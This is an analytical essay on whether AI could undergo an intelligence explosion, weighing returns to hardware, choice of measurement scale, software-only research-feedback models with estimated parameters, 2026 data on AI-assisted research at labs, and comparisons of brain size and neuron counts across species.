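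They attribute between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields to computing power. Each added unit had only a tiny effect, but the number of units grew enormously. Since 1990 computing power has grown by between 38 and 145 per cent a year, depending on the field, or between 25-fold and about 7,800-fold per decade. Users could afford much of this growth because Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, kept making computing power cheaper.

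The shape of the relationship matters more here than the percentages. Economists usually assume a power law, under which multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by some fixed factor. If that factor is 2, successive tenfold increases take performance from 100 to 200, 400 and 800. Thompson and colleagues instead found that linear improvements in performance needed exponential increases in computing power. Each tenfold increase then adds a fixed amount, so performance might go from 100 to 200, 300 and 400, with a smaller percentage gain each time.

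Thorstad relies mainly on this study to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. He argues that on almost any measure, exponential growth in computer capacity has led at best to linear growth in performance. He also notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad finds that implausible. He argues that anyone who believes it has to explain what "33 million times more intelligent" means and why such a gain would make computers proportionately better at designing machines.

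The study supports him on returns, with two qualifications. First, the gains it attributes to computing power include those from the changes in algorithms needed to use that power, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding hardware alone, which was probably smaller. Second, the results partly reflect the tasks. Small errors in a weather forecast multiply as the days go by, so even a perfectly intelligent forecaster would need a much more accurate starting point for each extra day of useful forecast.

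The argument about transistors is a strong reply to Bostrom's eighteen-month curve, which is based on the pace of past progress in hardware and software. It is a weaker reply to Chalmers, whose thesis doesn't mention transistors and could hold even if intelligence lagged far behind hardware.

Thorstad anticipates the objection that chess ratings and weather forecasts are poor measures of intelligence. He invites his opponents to propose a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and he wrote in 2022 that nobody had offered a plausible one. At least one candidate now exists, the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord notes that time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. He also warns against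 treating them as a measure of intelligence in general, because even a system with an infinite time horizon might lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

In a later version of the paper, Thorstad suggests that one way to give the numbers a meaning is to use the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence. Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system already knows, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. He also proposed a set of abstract puzzles for measuring it. Using this definition would identify a quantity to measure, but someone would still have to decide how much intelligence a difference in scores represents. A rise from 40 to 50 per cent on the puzzles need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 80 to 90.

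### The choice of scale

Elo ratings show how much this decision matters. The Elo model gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten. Felten puts the historical improvement of chess programs at about 50 points a year, or 1,500 points over 30 years. In terms of strength, the same improvement is 33 per cent a year, or about 5,600-fold over the whole period. Ord therefore thinks one could just as well say that chess programs have improved exponentially as that they have improved only linearly.

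Felten answered this objection in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He granted that one can turn any linear measure into an exponential one and back, so the question is which measure is more natural. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. A commenter, Sami Liedes, objected that only the order of the players is real and that any numbers attached to it are arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

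Liedes has the stronger argument here. Chess officials find Elo convenient for sorting people into classes, but that doesn't show that every 200 points represents the same increase in thinking ability. Error rates have the same problem, because a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent is small in percentage points but large as a ratio.

The choice of scale affects Thorstad's conclusion too. If computing power grew by 60 per cent a year, Felten's figure for Moore's law, it grew about 1.3-million-fold over those 30 years. Chess strength grew 5,600-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6 if one ignores the contribution of better algorithms. On this scale performance still grows more slowly than hardware, but it follows a power law rather than a logarithm. Squaring every player's strength gives a third scale, which changes neither the players' ranking nor the result of any game. The elasticity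 is then about 1.2, and chess performance appears to grow faster than hardware.

The same thing happens in the loop where I = ln H. If we define a new measure of intelligence, J = e^I, then J = H, and returns to hardware are proportional. The three assumptions about building become dH/dt = k ln J, dH/dt = kJ ln J and dH/dt = kJ^c. The machines and the amount of hardware on any given date are unchanged. The diminishing returns have moved from the link between hardware and intelligence to the link between intelligence and building. Evidence that intelligence rises slowly with hardware, whether from chess programs or from brains, therefore can't rule out an explosion by itself. It has to be combined with evidence, on the same scale, about how added intelligence affects further improvement.

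Chalmers writes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator on the original measure. On a logarithmic scale that starts at zero, every system gains the same fixed amount, so after the first step the percentage gains are 100, 50, 33 and so on, and the proportionality thesis is false on this scale. Chalmers therefore allows only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence well enough. This excludes absurd scales but is unlikely to settle whether to use Elo or its exponential.

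### What survives a change of scale

Ord shows that some conclusions don't depend on this choice. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one has a singularity, meaning that it passes every finite level before a certain date, the other has one at the same date. With dH/dt = k·e^(2I) and the starting values in the table, both hardware and intelligence go to infinity at ten years.

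Whether growth is super-exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. If dH/dt = kIH and I = ln H, then H grows doubly exponentially, I grows exponentially and ln I grows linearly, although all three describe the same machines. Ord gives another example, in which a score rises as t^10 on one scale and as 10 log t on another. The first curve gets steeper and the second flattens out, so progress seems to speed up or slow down depending on the scale. Whether returns are increasing or diminishing also depends on the scale.

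This is a problem for both sides. Ord's result shows that a mathematical singularity survives a change of scale, but an intelligence explosion doesn't need a singularity, and real machines will probably never reach one. An explosion needs accelerating growth, which can disappear when the scale changes. So can the slow growth that Felten and Thorstad offer as evidence against an explosion.

Measures that are not similar can disagree even about whether a singularity occurs. This happens when one has a maximum and the other doesn't, as with the percentage of correct answers and the average number of tasks between mistakes. Ord compares such cases to singularities in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained a singularity at the outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre remained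 whatever coordinates they used. Similarly, a measure of AI capability might go to infinity only because of how it is defined.

If one measure has a ceiling, similar measures have one too, but its height can differ between them. In chess the ceiling is perfect play. Felten reasons that a player who errs on 1 per cent of moves plays at least half of their 50-move games perfectly. That player would score at least 25 per cent against a perfect opponent and so can't be rated more than about 200 points lower. He cites research by Ken Regan and others that puts perfect play at around 3,600 points, while the best human players are rated around 2,800. The ceiling is thus 29 per cent above the human level on the Elo scale but a hundred times the human level in terms of strength, although both figures describe the same gap, in which a perfect player would take about 99 per cent of the points against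 the best humans.

Chalmers's definition of superintelligence has the same difficulty, because nobody can measure how far a human is above a mouse without first choosing a scale. If a mouse scores 1 and a human 100, superintelligence begins at 199 when comparing differences and at 10,000 when comparing ratios.

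## Speed, copies and better software as substitutes for larger hardware

Even if Davis is right that a larger machine is no more intelligent than a smaller one, a laboratory with one artificial researcher could run it faster, run more copies of it, or have it develop better algorithms. How much these changes could help depends on what research requires besides thinking.

### The value of speed

Davis wrote that running faster serves only "to save you time", because a slower system would eventually reach the same results. In his reply for MIRI, Bensinger agreed that speed saves time but thought this was reason enough to worry. He used Bostrom's estimate that it is physically possible to think at least a million times faster than a human brain. Light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and transistors already switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire.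 At that pace, an artificial scientist could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, 2,700 years' worth in a day and 250,000 years' worth in three months. Bensinger compared this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want. Such a person could plausibly become extremely rich and powerful.

The arithmetic is correct, but the factor of a million compares the speeds of components. A computer may need many switching operations to do the work of one neuron firing once, in which case the mind as a whole would speed up by much less. Bensinger's reply doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. A mind a thousand times faster than a human's would still do almost three years of human thinking in a day, and it could spend that time designing a better AI system.

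The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that "speed alone does not bring increased intelligence". Nobody has taught a dog to play chess, he argued, and a dog with a faster brain would presumably do no better. Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that nobody has done the experiment. He argued that a dog might learn to play decent chess if it trained for thousands of years, since animals have learned some sign language and simple arithmetic, and people missing most of their brain can have nearly normal abilities. He also pointed out that Intel's 286 processor was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster.

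The processor example fits Davis's view as well as Yampolskiy's. With enough memory, a slow processor could eventually transcribe a recording, and it fails at live speech only because it can't keep up. The dog example is a good objection to the idea that speed creates intelligence, but a weaker one to the explosion argument, which starts from a system that can already do AI research and would do more of it if it ran faster. In earlier work, Yampolskiy made a related distinction between improving performance and recursive self-improvement. Buying more memory or a faster processor improves a system's performance, but he did not count it as recursive self-improvement because the system gets no better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to invent a new kind of memory or a new algorithm.

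Experiments put a firmer limit on speed, because they are a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Bensinger concedes that a breakthrough might require a huge particle accelerator, and that building it could then delay progress more than the machine's thinking speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, predicts the biggest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. AI research falls in between, because its experiments don't require new buildings or human volunteers but do use a lot of computing power.

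### The software-only model

Copies increase the amount of research without making any single researcher cleverer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of AI workers at a given level of ability could grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent a year for human research effort. This estimate combines a roughly tenfold yearly improvement in how efficiently models run with growth of about 2.5 times a year in the computing power available to run them. As an example of the first trend, the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2022, fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in under three years.

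Some of this growth, including part of the tenfold improvement, comes from hardware. The essay links lower running costs to better training. It estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and that better training algorithms contribute about threefold a year. Growth would therefore be much slower at a laboratory that could buy no more chips.

A software-only explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips. The usual model of it adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

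dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Applied to AI, the symbols have these meanings:

- **A** is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research labour it provides per unit of computing power.
- **L** is the total amount of research labour.
- **δ** is the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ**, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way. Doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, which is less than double if λ is below 1, because some of them duplicate work.
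- **β**, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the percentage improvement from a given amount of labour by 2^β.

If the amount of labour is constant, A has an exponent of 1 − β. This is less than 1, so progress is slower than exponential. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and do it as well as people. Labour is then computing power times efficiency, L = CA, and substituting this into the equation gives

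dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this is the earlier power law with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers, which multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^β.

For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 16 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the infinite series takes about 6.3 years, though real generation times would stop the process before then. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and there is no explosion.

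### From more labour to more intelligence

The software-only model doesn't require any system to become more intelligent, which is why Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards the model as something like a lower bound on what might happen, because the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent at any point, and the best plan would presumably combine both kinds of improvement. This is reasonable if there are improvements in intelligence to find, but otherwise only the labour explosion would be possible.

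*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, states the missing assumption in a footnote. Their model, like the one above, is about the quality of algorithms and the number of AI systems. They add that intelligence would also explode if it kept rising without limit as effective training compute grew. Effective training compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

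This assumption is close to the one Davis attacked. If intelligence depends only on the product of hardware and efficiency, then an algorithm that is ten times more efficient has the same effect as ten times as many chips. So if intelligence stops rising as hardware grows, it also stops rising as algorithms of this kind improve. The assumption is stronger than an explosion requires, because a ceiling far above the human level would still allow one, but intelligence does have to rise. It could rise through an algorithm that gives a system a new ability, instead of the same abilities with less computation. The elephant objection wouldn't apply to such an algorithm, but the software-only model doesn't describe it.

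Ord gives a reason to doubt that effective compute would be enough. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. In fields without such a check, performance might level off even with unlimited effective compute.

Still, a labour explosion could matter a great deal without any rise in individual intelligence. A million copies of a good engineer might finish in months what would take a human team decades, provided the work can be divided well enough among them and doesn't have to wait for experiments.

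### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether λ is greater than β is an empirical question. In Jones's model, if research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort therefore gives an estimate of λ/β. If efficiency grew by 30 per cent a year and effort by 20 per cent, the ratio would be about 1.5, and a software-only explosion would be possible, since that requires a ratio above 1.

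In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared this simple division with three statistical methods and applied them to the productivity of the US economy, computer chess and other software. For chess, they used Stockfish, a free, frequently updated program, and measured how much less computing power newer versions needed to play as well as older ones from 2013 to 2024. Progress was fairly steady apart from a jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

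Measuring the effort was much harder. One could count only the people working on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the smaller group can grow far faster because it starts with very few people, so counting only that group makes the returns look lower. Researchers may also have used more computing power for their experiments each year. Leaving this out makes the returns look too high, because it attributes improvements to researchers that came partly from hardware.

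Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort makes the model fit the data significantly better than assuming effort has no effect (λ = 0). Nobody believes research is useless, so this result shows how little we can conclude from the data. Whitfill and Wu take the survey to mean that returns may be high enough for a software-only explosion, though the evidence is imperfect and differs between fields.

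Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more confident. They argue from evidence about how research effort improves AI algorithms that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. They also consider two bottlenecks. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing an algorithm can use a lot of computing power. They see possible workarounds because better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, and improving AI systems might keep shortening them.

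Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that studies of past software and AI progress, including the two just described, find that software progress would not accelerate with a constant amount of human research. An explosion needs the extra labour that AI systems would supply.

### Computing power for experiments

The software-only model assumes that research needs only labour. Whitfill and Wu add computing power for experiments. The effect of this addition depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, firms use σ per cent more computing power per worker. Researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either input eventually holds back research.

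The following table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows and computing power stays the same. It uses the standard formula, which Whitfill and Wu also use, and gives the two inputs equal weight at the start.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.893 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | none | 1.8-fold | 2.9-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1,000-fold | none | 2.0-fold | 16-fold | 330-fold |
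| Unlimited | none | 2-fold | 325-fold | unlimited |

For any σ below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and a software-only explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then produce an explosion. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. However, the table shows that the ceiling can be high when σ is just below 1. Artificial researchers could then multiply research effort by hundreds before a shortage of computing power stopped them, which might be enough for a very fast rise.

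Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, with 2014 to 2024 as the main period. They compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices and obtained a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes.

They then assumed that research depends on how many experiments a firm can run at close to full size, because useful experiments may have to grow with the leading models. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

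Both results reflect the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms used far more of it per employee, which looks like substituting computing power for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

Neither estimate is reliable. If computing power alone were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. The estimate that accounts for model size relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every firm in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of full-size experiments had never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues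 cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not distort the result, but nobody knows whether the error stayed constant.

The more optimistic result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.893. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this drop crosses the threshold that determines whether an explosion is possible in their model.

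Researchers might avoid full-size experiments by working on small models. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over to the largest models, the same computers can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't affect the conditions for an explosion. To affect them, the advantage would have to keep growing, for instance because AI systems became better than people at using results from small models to predict results from large ones.

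Hardware may also limit how much a better algorithm helps once someone has found it. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that much algorithmic progress in AI has helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further improvements have no effect until the laboratory gets more chips. This may overstate the problem. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large models only because they expected to have more chips every year, and with a fixed supply they might have looked for other kinds of improvement.

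However, the supply need not stay fixed for long. The working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, provides a general method for combining several feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues explain that better AI systems raise economic output or a firm's revenue, and the money buys more computing power and data, which lead to better AI systems. In their version of the model, the strengths of the loops add up, and growth accelerates if the total is more than 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the loops that run through money added 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate, although neither part would be enough alone. The loops that run through the wider economy would be slower, because it takes time to earn the money and build the chips.

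### Benthall's argument that algorithms run out

Benthall (2015) argued in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that better algorithms could not improve a system much without more hardware and data. He was responding to Bostrom, whose equation gives steady growth instead of an explosion if recalcitrance, the resistance to improvement, rises in proportion to effort. Benthall thought this might happen if a system found the easy improvements first.

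To show that recalcitrance really would rise, Benthall looked at prediction, which he considered part of every kind of intelligence that matters for an explosion. He modelled a predictor that uses Bayes's rule, the mathematical rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. It starts with a prior, meaning the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees any data, and adjusts these probabilities as data arrive. Such a system can improve in only four ways:

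- It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It can have a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without using data.
- It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concluded that a system trying to become a better predictor would mainly need faster hardware and better data. Both might become harder to get as the system improved. He acknowledged that this was not a decisive argument against an explosion.

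The list shows that limits exist, but not how far away they are. Calculating Bayes's rule exactly for a rich set of hypotheses is far beyond any computer, so all practical systems use approximations, and these could get much better before they were perfect. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700. Benthall's argument includes no estimate of such gains, past or future.

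His point about data has held up better. Cunningham and colleagues quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", which includes filtering training text and buying specialised material. If Millidge is right, some of what looks like better software is better data. A laboratory may be able to gain from filtering only once, but AI systems could help to create new training tasks, so data need not be a fixed limit either.

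The gains could also run out in some parts of the software before others. If code already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most where results are easy to check, and they describe the likely outcome as a growth spurt. The spurt would end once the parts that AI cannot improve became the bottleneck, and it could resume only when AI systems learned to improve those parts too.

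### Measurements of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They call the threshold a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress in AI capabilities keeps speeding up with no increase in human researchers or training compute. To measure capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI systems in one number. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

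- **The return to research.** This is the ratio λ/β. They set it at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. They inferred this from the effect of additional training compute.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one more point on the index increases research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

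The product exceeds 1 if each additional point increases research effort by at least 15 per cent. To test this, the group compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the time of the earlier release, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. An increase of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive over the 16 points. A fourfold increase is about 9 per cent per point, below the threshold.

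The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the staff's own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a gain on human tasks is usually larger than the gain in research as a whole, which also depends on computing power. The figure also refers to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found smaller self-reported gains, of 1.4 to 2 times.

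The threshold is even less certain than the 9 per cent. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, but the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5 times, for training small models, to 10 times, for all kinds of software improvement combined. With the other inputs unchanged, the lowest estimate raises the threshold to about 42 per cent and the highest lowers it to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. AI progress is plausibly not yet sustaining itself, but the calculation is too rough to establish this.

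There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues collect several indications from the companies themselves:

- Anthropic reported that the number of lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Anthropic also compared the research decisions of its models with those of its researchers. Models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.
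- In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI systems writing code inside the company had grown a hundredfold in six months.

These figures all come from companies with an interest in the result, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The growth in computing at OpenAI is more informative than most because it shows how much the company values the work. But it measures spending, not progress, and a share that started small may still be small after a large increase.

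In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent, and forecasters with strong records 8 per cent, that growth in effective compute would become three times faster by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two predictions are not directly comparable, since a system could build its successor without making progress three times faster.

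An acceleration might also improve some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely in the near term for "narrow" capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, than for the "broad" ones that most economic work requires. Bensinger's restatement of the argument left this possibility open. Current systems are already uneven within AI research. In AI companies' own tests, they generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but fail most of the time at complicated debugging.

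## Brain size and intelligence across species

Animal brains differ in size by a factor of more than ten thousand, so comparing species seems an obvious way to learn how added hardware affects intelligence. Davis remarked that no useful measure of intelligence covers all species, and that a supercomputer might be to a human only as an elephant is to a mouse.

Davis mentions the elephant while denying that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The comparison could therefore mean that elephants are hardly more intelligent than mice despite their enormous brains, or that they are much more intelligent but that intelligence does little to increase what they can do. Only the first possibility concerns the returns to hardware.

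In his reply for MIRI, Bensinger argued that the advantages Bostrom lists for machines have little in common with the differences between mammals' brains. Programmers can edit software, copy it and let several systems share one memory, while elephants have no such advantage over mice. These abilities would also be hard to evolve, so their absence from nature is little evidence about whether engineers can build them. Bensinger expected some of the resulting gaps to be orders of magnitude larger than that between an elephant and a mouse.

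The reply works for copying, editing and sharing memory. It is weaker for size, because animal brains already vary greatly in size. An African elephant's brain weighs about 11,000 times as much as a mouse's. If that difference adds little to an animal's intelligence, anyone who expects a machine ten times larger to be much more intelligent needs to explain why size would matter more for machines.

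### Five measures of a brain

Zoologists have used several measures of the hardware in a brain, and the ranking of species depends on which one they choose. The oldest is simply brain mass. Large animals tend to have large brains, however, and part of a large brain may do nothing except run a large body. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, corrects for this by dividing a species' brain mass by the brain mass expected for an animal of its body size. In the version devised by the neuroscientist Harry Jerison, with both masses in grams, the formula is

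EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

An average mammal has an EQ of 1. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives humans an EQ of 7 relative to other mammals and 3 relative to other primates.

The other three measures depend on counting neurons. Researchers can count them in the whole brain or only in the part that does most of the flexible processing, which is the cerebral cortex in mammals and a related region called the pallium in birds. Neuron density is the number of neurons divided by the mass of the tissue. Most recent counts use a method that the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed. Researchers break the tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that come from neurons, and count the nuclei in a sample.

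| Species | Brain mass | EQ | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium | Neurons per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 7.4 | 86 billion | 16 billion | 57 million |
| Chimpanzee | 0.39 kg | 2.6 | about 28 billion | 6–7 billion | about 72 million |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 56 million |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3 kg | about 2 | unknown | 37 billion | unknown |
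| Raven | 14 g | 1.0 | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 154 million |
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 0.4 | 71 million | 14 million | 170 million |

The human, elephant and mouse neuron counts come from Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues. The raven's come from *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016), and the pilot whale's from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014). The chimpanzee's whole-brain figure is an estimate based on other primates. The EQs use Jerison's formula and typical body masses of 70 kg for a human, 45 kg for a chimpanzee, 5 tonnes for an elephant, 1.5 tonnes for a pilot whale, 1.2 kg for a raven and 25 g for a mouse. The formula describes mammals, so the raven's EQ is only a rough guide.

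Elephants have far more brain mass and total neurons than humans, but only about a third as many cortical neurons, slightly fewer than chimpanzees. This is because 251 billion of the elephant's 257 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports a usual ratio of 0.26 cortical neurons to each cerebellar neuron in mammals, compared with 1.6 in parrots. The ratio in elephants is about 0.02.

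The pilot whale is harder to explain away, because its cortex has 37 billion neurons, more than twice as many as a human's. Mortensen and colleagues counted cells in thin slices under a microscope and scaled up, while Herculano-Houzel used a different method, so the whale and human figures may not be fully comparable. But the same kind of slice count in humans gives around 20 billion, which is still far fewer than in the whale.

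### How the number of neurons grows with the brain

Herculano-Houzel's main finding was that the same increase in brain mass adds different numbers of neurons in different groups of animals. As she reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons on average, spaced further apart, but in primates neuron size hardly changes as brains get larger.

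If N is the number of neurons and M is brain mass, these figures correspond to

- rodents: M ∝ N^1.55, so N ∝ M^0.65
- primates: M ∝ N^1.04, so N ∝ M^0.96

The exponents on M are elasticities, so a brain that is 1 per cent larger has about 0.65 per cent more neurons in a rodent and almost 1 per cent more in a primate. The gap becomes large over a wide range of brain sizes. Herculano-Houzel calculates that a rodent with a human-sized brain would have about 12 billion neurons, and that a rodent with a human's 86 billion neurons would need a brain of more than 35 kg. The human brain has about the number of neurons expected in a primate brain of its size.

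Neuron density normally falls as brains get larger. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* reports this pattern across a sample of 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. Birds start from a much higher density. Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and that crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the forebrain. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs 21 g, about a quarter as much as a rhesus monkey's, but its pallium has about 1.9 billion neurons, slightly more than the monkey's cortex.

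An elephant's brain has 11,000 times the mass of a mouse's but only about 400 times as many cortical neurons. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. If cortical neurons are the relevant hardware, an elephant has less hardware than a human, so its lower intelligence is not surprising.

The claim that the number of cortical neurons is the right measure of a brain's hardware needs independent support, because anyone could pick a measure on which humans beat elephants and call it correct. Herculano-Houzel's group has argued for the claim, and *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the number of cortical neurons as a major determinant of what a species can do. But a count treats a large neuron with many connections as equal to a small one with few, and connections are also part of a brain's hardware. The count deserves trust only if it predicts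 how animals perform on tests.

### Primates

Robert Deaner, a psychologist at Grand Valley State University, and his colleagues used published experiments to rank 24 primate genera, or groups of closely related species. According to Discover's *what are the smartest primates*, Deaner sorted the tests into nine types, such as finding a way through a maze. Few genera did well on one type of test and especially badly on another. The great apes ranked near the top and lemurs near the bottom. These results suggested a general ability that some primates have more of than others.

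The team then checked which of eight brain measures best predicted this ability. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reported in 2007 that the sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, were good predictors, but the measures that corrected for body size were not. Deaner concluded that larger species are mostly just more intelligent, whereas scientists had assumed that larger animals need larger brains to run their bodies.

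*Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, a later study, reports a similar result for 41 species that had taken the same memory test. Performance was related to total brain size and not to EQ. The relationship grew stronger as the analysts removed species with few tested animals, as one would expect if it is real and small samples had obscured it. Across 46 primate species, scores on eight tests of planning and control also rise with brain size, although the best single predictor is the hippocampus, a region involved in memory.

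The pattern in primates has clear exceptions. In Deaner's ranking, spider monkeys come above gorillas, whose brains are more than four times as large. *The lemur baseline* reports results for three lemur species on tests that apes and monkeys had already taken. The mouse lemur's brain weighs about 2 g and the ruffed lemur's more than ten times as much, but the species' scores did not differ significantly. Lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on tests about objects but equally well on social tests.

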